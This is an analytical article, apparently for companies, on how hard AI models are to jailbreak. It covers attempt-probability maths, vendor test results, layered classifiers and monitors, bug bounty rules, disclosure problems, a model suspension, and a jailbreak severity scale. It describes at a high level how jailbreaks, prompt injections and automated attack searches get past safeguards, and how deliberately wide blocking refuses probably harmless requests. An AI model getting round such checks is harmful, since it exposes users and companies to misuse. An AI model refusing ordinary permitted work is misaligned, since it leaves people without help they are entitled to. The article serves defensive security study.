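A proof that a successful attack exists does not show how hard the attack is to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, and an attacker could in principle find it by trying every possible key. For a 128-bit key, this would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. People still sensibly rely on encryption, because cryptographers have spent decades looking for faster attacks on the best methods without finding a practical one.

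Nobody has comparable evidence that jailbreaks must be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues' formula limits how long the prompt needs to be, but not how long an attacker would take to write it. Attackers can't try every possible prompt, but they don't search at random either. The theorems therefore don't show whether jailbreaking a given model takes little effort or a prohibitive amount, which researchers can only find out by testing it.

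Ordinary software has no general proof of security either. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that could correctly determine whether any given program is secure, but engineers can still prove that a particular program has a particular property, especially if the program is small. They can state precisely that an ordinary employee must never open a payroll file, then examine the code that enforces the rule. "Never help with anything harmful" is much harder to state precisely. Even with a precise rule, engineers would have to show that the model's behavior always complies with it, and nobody can read the model's billions of weights like code.

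### How a parameterised query rules out an attack

Some defences in conventional software rule out a class of attack by design. Parameterised queries, for example, prevent SQL injection by keeping the database command separate from the text a user types.

GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives the example of a query that looks up a customer's account balance. The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a question mark where the name will go, and the program supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever the user types only as a name to look up. If someone types a hostile command, the database searches for a customer with that name and presumably finds none.

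This protection doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, and a cleverer attacker doesn't weaken it. If someone did get a command through as a name, that would be a bug in the database software, which its maker could fix. But the protection does nothing about stolen passwords, and developers have to remember to use it. GitHub also notes that some parts of a query can't be parameterised, so developers may have to secure those by hand.

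The NCSC has argued that LLMs have no equivalent defence against prompt injection. Jailbreaks would be a problem even if they did. If a model could perfectly separate its user's instructions from the documents it reads, a jailbreak typed by the user would still be a genuine instruction from someone entitled to give one. The model would have to decide whether to obey it, which depends on what the instruction means and what the user intends to do with the answer.

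Developers can still get this kind of guarantee for parts of the system that don't depend on the model's judgement. Glukhov and colleagues' templates prevent a model from sending unapproved text, whatever the prompt. An HR assistant that searches with an employee's own permissions can't reveal salary files that the search doesn't return.

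## How hard are current models to jailbreak?

The best-protected models of 2026 are much harder to jailbreak than those of 2024, but expert testers keep succeeding. The difficulty varies enormously by model and type of request. Developers have put most of their effort into blocking help with biological weapons and serious hacking, so results in those areas provide little evidence of whether a model will keep a company's salary files secret.

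### Success over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of jailbreak attempts on a model succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, which is easy to automate.

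Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a test of 100 jailbreak prompts gives a success rate of 1% because one prompt always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who tries all 100 is certain to succeed and can reuse the working prompt until the developer blocks it, while one who keeps resending one of the other 99 will always fail. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later attempts. Developers can lower those chances. OpenAI, for example, applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk.

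Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding and a probability $q$ of getting the account banned instead. If the attacker carries on until one or the other happens, the probability of succeeding first is

$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 4% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, unlimited attempts would make success practically certain. An attacker with ten accounts has an 89% chance of succeeding with at least one of them. Bans therefore work best when accounts are hard to get, but criminals who trade in stolen access keys have a ready supply.

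Bans are also hard to target when a company's staff or customers all reach a model through the company's account. The provider may be unable to tell one user who keeps trying to jailbreak it from hundreds of ordinary ones. OpenAI lets businesses attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

### What safety training achieves alone

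Researchers often test models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which makes them easy to compare. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, so a good score on a fixed test can overstate how hard a model is to jailbreak. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated 12 recent defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original evaluations.

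OpenAI used both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, so the results mainly measure its safety training. For the fixed test, automated attackers wrote prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model refused. It includes GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September.

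| Subject of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

The table exaggerates the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, because the attackers had aimed their prompts at older models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the improvement isn't just memorisation. A company should check the results for the model it uses, since on cybersecurity the cheaper GPT-6 Sol let through more than twice as many attacks as Astra.

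Astra still failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. Someone with the same prompts would soon find out which ones worked and discard the rest.

In OpenAI's other test, automated attackers conversed with the model and adapted their strategy to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attacks, which is much closer to what a defender needs. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training. This test therefore gives better evidence than the fixed one that safety training has become more robust in general.

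Resistance to prompt injection has improved as well. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of injection attempts that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks designed to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. With Astra's safeguards switched on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed averaged 8.5% across the scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

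If all the scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, an 8.5% success rate over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over 100. Some scenarios are surely easier than others, which would lower the figure for 100 attempts, but an attacker who learned from failures could raise it. Either way, a company whose assistant reads thousands of outside emails can't treat the remaining risk as negligible.

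### The layers around the model

Developers no longer rely on safety training alone for their strongest models. Anthropic says it protects Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, with safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring (reviewing activity afterwards). It accepts that each has gaps and relies on the combination.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model. The user still gets a reply, but from a model without the abilities that make Fable 5 dangerous if misused.

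Anthropic trains these classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. In a revision described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the rules with expert advice, produced new training examples from them, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. They did not have to retrain Fable 5 itself.

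OpenAI checks conversations in two stages. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model that can reason about OpenAI's policy then decides whether to block the answer. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the main model's activations for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. If it finds them, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to let it continue. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it, so this monitoring could catch attacks that have got past the model's refusals.

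Access controls let developers offer the same model on different terms to different people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is a similar scheme for security staff. When the company asked Astra to write exploits that demonstrate a vulnerability, the model completed 2.4% of the tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue.

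A criminal who took over a Daybreak Blue account could therefore get most of this help without a jailbreak. OpenAI plans for compromised accounts and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

Offline monitoring can find harm that no single conversation reveals, such as malware that someone has requested in harmless-looking parts. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, although it says this policy has hurt its standing with customers. Reviewers can ban the account and improve the classifiers, but they can't take back an answer the attacker has already received.

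These layers make it harder to tell whether a model has been jailbroken. Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this wasn't a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards, because getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch off the separate protections. That describes the design fairly, but if the screenshots are genuine, the answers reached the user, so the classifiers either missed them or were never meant to block them.

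### The safety margin

A classifier will misjudge some requests near the line between harmless and harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifier to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so it also blocks some that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests a "safety margin". The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

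For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware or evading security software. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as penetration testing and exploit development. Professionals do this work every day, but the classifiers should block it too, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell who is authorised.
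- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. The classifiers should allow these, and any blocks are mistakes.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, the attacker gets past the classifier but only for requests within the margin, or sometimes for an ambiguous request just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour and little else. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks.

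Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be minor, including the one that led to the model's temporary withdrawal that month. In that case, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor, but the comparison is a good reason to agree, because an attacker could have got the same code from a much weaker model.

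Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic knew about this technique and trained against it, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

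### How the layers hold up against experts

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early experiment that measured how much classifiers add to safety training. The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long obsolete, on a large set of machine-written jailbreak prompts. With safety training alone, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding classifiers cut that to 4.4%, and the system refused only slightly more harmless requests. But in a public challenge soon afterwards, one participant found a universal jailbreak against a system protected in this way.

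The most useful independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards.

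Finding a jailbreak has become much harder in at least one area, requests for help with biological misuse. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

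Even so, seven hours is about one working day, which is not much for a criminal group that plans to use the jailbreak for months. The comparison also covers only one pair of systems, and AISI doesn't say whether they came from the same developer. It attributes the progress to better safety training, added classifiers and faster fixing of universal jailbreaks, but doesn't work out how much each contributed.

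In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the expert time needed to find a jailbreak a weaker measure of security. When a program does the searching, the main obstacles are the cost of running it and the chance that the provider notices the failed attempts. Classifiers that check one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern of failures across conversations, so later review and account bans become more important.

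Developers have since reported better results for their newer systems. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI hired four private organisations to attack it. The testers could see which safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary users can't, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained. This is a sensible way to judge danger, but the testers may still have got some forbidden answers.

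OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. Just running Astra for one part of this search took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. The attacking programs also had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find. An outside attacker would probably need more computing to find the same weaknesses, though only one attacker has to succeed.

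Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 at the end of June. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of any jailbreak in the highest band of the company's proposed severity scale. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but those systems were older, so Anthropic's reports don't contradict that finding. The reports also don't make it likely that the newer systems have no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type. Both companies aim to make jailbreaks hard to find and to find the serious ones first.

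### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

Every increase in the safety margin blocks more innocent users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. The rate was far higher for some users because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all questions about biology. People who asked about symptoms or their own test results got answers from a weaker model.

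In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more precise rules, which cut these biology-related interventions by about 85%. It could do this without giving up its main protections because many of the blocked questions were plainly harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

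SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, measured the same trade-off in OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra scored much higher in OpenAI's own test of its safety training, responding safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests. Most of the gap probably arises because the two testers chose different questions and have different views of what a model should refuse, so safety scores from different testers may not be directly comparable.

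Security teams bear much of the burden of the extra checks. Under standard access, Astra completed only 7.4% of tasks that involved testing a system by attacking it, compared with 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may also slow or stop legitimate work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity, including agents' long-running tasks. Companies that plan to depend on such a model should first test it on their own work.

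### Where protection is thinner

Resistance to jailbreaks is strongest in the most heavily guarded models, on the subjects they guard most heavily. AISI found that safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much easier to bypass, and that models answered some of these requests without any jailbreak. Some very recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, widely available techniques, while others took experts many hours.

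Companies can't rely on a more capable model being harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship ($R^2 = 0.097$, meaning differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). A developer's investment in safeguards mattered much more.

Open-weight models are the least protected, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Developers can try removing dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight models that design proteins, but that further training could undo it. AISI also found in July that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the best closed models may therefore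 keep a new ability from most attackers for only a few months, though defenders can use that time to fix the flaws it would help attackers find.

Companies also face threats that these classifiers don't target. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud or social engineering unless they involve malware or other hacking, though separate classifiers cover some of what they leave out. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt. And these classifiers wouldn't stop an HR assistant from revealing a colleague's salary.

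A company that relies on its system prompt to protect such information depends on the model's training to put the operator's instructions above the user's. OpenAI tests this separately, and Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the operator's instructions. That is an excellent rate when the risk is an embarrassing chatbot reply. But if that rate held for every attempt and 1,000 employees each tried ten times, there would be a 63% chance that at least one attempt would succeed.

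## Do vendors and governments treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability?

Software companies publish which kinds of security flaws they want reported, rate how severe each one is, and pay for some reports through bug bounties. AI developers now have similar rules, and most of them treat a jailbreak as a security vulnerability only if it gives someone access to another person's data or permissions. A jailbreak that just produces forbidden text usually gets no severity rating and no reward. In June 2026, however, the US government forced a leading model offline because of a jailbreak.

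### How companies sort reports

Microsoft publishes a severity table for flaws in its AI systems. The company rates a prompt injection Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to Important. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that needed no click, fits the Critical rating.

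Microsoft lists harmful content separately and gives these reports no severity rating. It decides whether a report is in scope for investigation partly by how detailed the model's answer was and how easily people could find the information elsewhere. If a jailbreak gets Copilot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, Microsoft could therefore investigate it but would not rate it on its severity scale, which runs up to Critical.

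In 2024 guidance for companies that build AI products, Microsoft described a jailbreak as a technique whose severity should be judged only by its consequences. The harm is limited if only the person who asked for the harmful text receives it. The same technique is more serious if it triggers automated actions or produces content that other people see. The guidance also tells companies to assume that any generative model can be jailbroken and to limit the damage in advance.

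Google's reward programme for AI flaws, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report these through its products instead, because it doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle content problems. It pays for certain effects, including up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product. A prompt injection that did this would presumably qualify, despite the exclusion.

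In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. Even this programme generally excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model rude or reveal what a search engine would find. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to harm and that it can fix with specific steps. The programme does cover prompt injections that hijack someone's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be dangerous because an attacker can send many emails.

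OpenAI makes an exception for biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, starting from a new chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. This fits Microsoft's principle of judging a jailbreak by its consequences, since an answer that helped someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic even if the jailbreak affected nobody else's account.

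### What the rules imply about boundaries

A bounty programme's scope is weak evidence of whether a company regards something as a security boundary. Companies can fix flaws they don't pay for, and Microsoft pays for reports about some Windows protections it hasn't promised to repair. OpenAI's offer for a universal jailbreak likewise didn't commit it to fixing every jailbreak.

How companies sort reports is better evidence. OpenAI wants reports of users accessing data or features beyond their permissions to go to its conventional security programme. Microsoft's highest rating for prompt injection also depends on harm to another user. Both companies cover the separation between users in their ordinary security rules, but neither promises in those rules to treat every way around a refusal as a defect.

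A company might exclude jailbreaks because they are too numerous to pay for, or because it handles them elsewhere, so the exclusion doesn't establish that refusals are easy to get past. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Google as saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

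The rules affect who has to fix a problem. If an employee jailbreaks an HR assistant into revealing salary files, the developer of the underlying model would probably not treat this as a vulnerability in its product, so the employer would have to fix it.

Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt to be a vulnerability, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. A business that puts a password in its system prompt shouldn't expect either company to treat the leak as a bug.

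### Reporting a jailbreak

Researchers who find a serious jailbreak may struggle to report it to the developer. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, also tried the feedback buttons in Google's products. They found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a jailbreak technique, and they got no acknowledgement.

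Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For biological and chemical weapons, both companies require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's forbids them to discuss even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is unclear whether researchers who sign either agreement may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

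Secrecy is useful while a jailbreak still works, because publishing it would give it to criminals. But conventional software companies usually ask researchers to keep quiet for a few months and then let them publish. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to asking people to sign an NDA to report a flaw. If a jailbreak stays secret permanently, a company may never learn that the model behind its assistant had a universal jailbreak for three months, whereas it can read an advisory about a flaw in its database software and check whether anyone exploited it.

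Anthropic's newer programme, for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, is much more open than its older one. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected developers and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's action against Fable 5. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that information about biological weapons may remain dangerous for longer after a fix.

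They want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

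However, a coordinator can't make a developer respond. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a researcher who, with collaborators from the institute's CERT division, had described ways around Claude's protections in July. The researcher says that a jailbreak still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about it. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how dangerous the jailbreak is.

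### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, one of those partners, then found the technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and write an exploit for one of them.

The report reached US officials within days. The administration and Anthropic described it very differently, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. When the company didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce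 Department used export controls, which restrict who can receive a technology. The US had never used them to restrict an AI model before.

The order, issued on Friday 12 June, barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. This included Anthropic's non-citizen staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

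Anthropic then tested other models for comparison, and all of them could write the same exploit code. It also found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If these findings are right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 could not have kept these results from them. But Anthropic ran the tests after the order, and on 12 June officials may not have known whether Amazon's technique would also unlock something worse.

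Moussouris, who called the behaviour "the model working as intended", said on a podcast that she had reviewed parts of Amazon's report, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. Anthropic agreed that the work was routine and defensive, but said that it fell within Fable 5's safety margin. On that account, Amazon did get past a safeguard, but the safeguard was blocking something probably harmless.

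While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of government-approved US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

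### What the suspension meant for customers

Companies usually worry that a jailbreak will leak their data or help someone attack them. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model for 19 days because of a jailbreak of somebody else's account, which their own security could not have prevented. The model had been available for only three days, so few of them could have depended on it heavily. A similar order would be much more disruptive to a company that had had the model built into its customer service or software development for a year.

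The order would have caused problems even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. On a company's team of engineers from several countries, only some would have kept access. An automated agent that works for the whole team has no nationality, so the company would have had to work out who was allowed to use the agent's output.

Fable 5's new classifier sends more harmless coding requests to a weaker model, so a company's automated process might keep running but produce poorer results. Customers can expect more changes at short notice, because Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

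A company that can't tolerate this should have another model ready and already tested on the company's own work. An older model from the same provider would have been enough in June, since the order covered only the two newest models, but a different provider gives more protection.

CNAS argues that the government needs a standing process for handling reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity before the government chose a response. That response could range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access, so companies would still face some risk of losing a model. But under this process, officials would have tested Amazon's technique against weaker models before deciding whether to act.

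Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. It will also join a federal clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, set up under a 2 June executive order. In this respect, the US government has begun to receive jailbreak reports much as it receives reports of software flaws.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners, who include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Amazon's report had started the episode. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

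An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
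| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

If the scores for the four axes are $G$, $B$, $E$ and $D$, in the order of the table, the total is

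$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G = 0 \\ G + B + E + D & \text{if } G > 0 \end{cases}$$

The total determines the initial level. Under the first line of the formula, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is CJS-0, even if it is public, easy to use and works on everything. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting a model to produce an SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

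Assessors can raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to block the technique, or if attackers could combine the technique with another known weakness.

Anthropic distinguishes skill at hacking from skill at jailbreaking. A technique that requires an expert prompter but produces output that helps an expert hacker would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

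If weaker models really could do everything Amazon reported, Amazon's technique would score little or nothing for capability gain and might therefore be rated CJS-0. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that would produce this rating, but the criterion is still sensible because attackers can switch models.

### One jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging program built into much other software. Researchers discovered it in November 2021, when an estimated 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. Attackers could use it to steal data, install ransomware or take over machines.

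Suppose that a model capable of finding Log4Shell had existed in December 2021, that no other tool could find the flaw, and that somebody had jailbroken the model to find it. The capability gain would have been large. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, but its scores on the other axes would still have counted. An assessor could also have raised the final level because the output was a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

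If somebody used the same technique on the same model today and got the same output, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every vulnerability scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero.

Log4Shell itself still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. A company that never updated Log4j is in at least as much danger as it was in 2021, because attackers now have plenty of tools for finding the flaw. A jailbroken model adds nothing to that danger, but a low CJS level is no reason for a company to put off fixing the vulnerability that the model found.

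Because the baseline moves, a score should also include a date. A jailbreak that unlocks an ability unique to the strongest model may matter much less a few months later, when a freely available model has the same ability. Meanwhile, its discoverability score may rise as the technique spreads.

If several developers release powerful models with weak safeguards, the baseline rises, and jailbreaks of a better-protected model score lower. The lower scores are appropriate for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, because attackers can use the less protected models instead. But low scores across the industry could then mean that dangerous help is available everywhere.

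### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, welcomed the scale but warned that companies had misused CVSS for years. A CVSS base score rates a flaw without accounting for whether anyone is exploiting it or whether a company's vulnerable system is reachable from the internet. Many companies used it anyway to decide which flaws to fix first. The newsletter cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random, and notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped using CVSS to set federal repair deadlines.

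A CJS level also leaves out the circumstances of a particular company. The same jailbreak is a much smaller problem in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change live systems. Intigriti's *Beyond CVSS* lists deployment and business context among the difficulties in scoring AI safety findings. Companies could add this context themselves, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most didn't with CVSS.

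Microsoft's advice that a jailbreak has no severity of its own concerns incidents in a particular product, where investigators can find out what the jailbreak did. Anthropic, by contrast, can't know in advance who will use a jailbreak of Fable 5 or against whom, so it has to estimate what the technique could make possible. A company that uses Fable 5 needs both judgements. The CJS level can help it understand how urgently Anthropic will respond, but the likely damage depends on what the company's own assistant can access. The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that reveals salary files has no meaningful CJS level.

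Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies controlling the scale that rates their own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but share this concern, because a developer that boasts of surviving expert attacks has a reason to understate the severity of those that succeed. Resilient Cyber would prefer OWASP to run the system, alongside its AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project and admits to being biased, though Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented.

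There are already several competing scales for rating jailbreaks. CNAS proposed its own four axes, including "depth", which measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or an agent's long-running task. The CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, although it matters greatly to companies that use agents. According to CNAS, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute broke Fable 5's safeguards for single replies within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to agents' work.

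0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older score, from a bug bounty that pays for jailbreaks. The score runs from 0 to 10, and 40% of it depends on the share of tested vendors and models that a technique affects. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore gets at least 4, whatever it gets them to do, whereas the CJS scale would give it nothing if it offered attackers no new ability. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many developers to warn than for deciding whether the public is in danger.

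Anthropic has begun to use its own scale for grading jailbreaks, including in September's system card for Fable 5.1. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. If the Forum's members adopt the system, they could compare jailbreaks on a common scale, but AI companies would still set the standard for judging their own models.

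## Which controls hold when the model is jailbroken?

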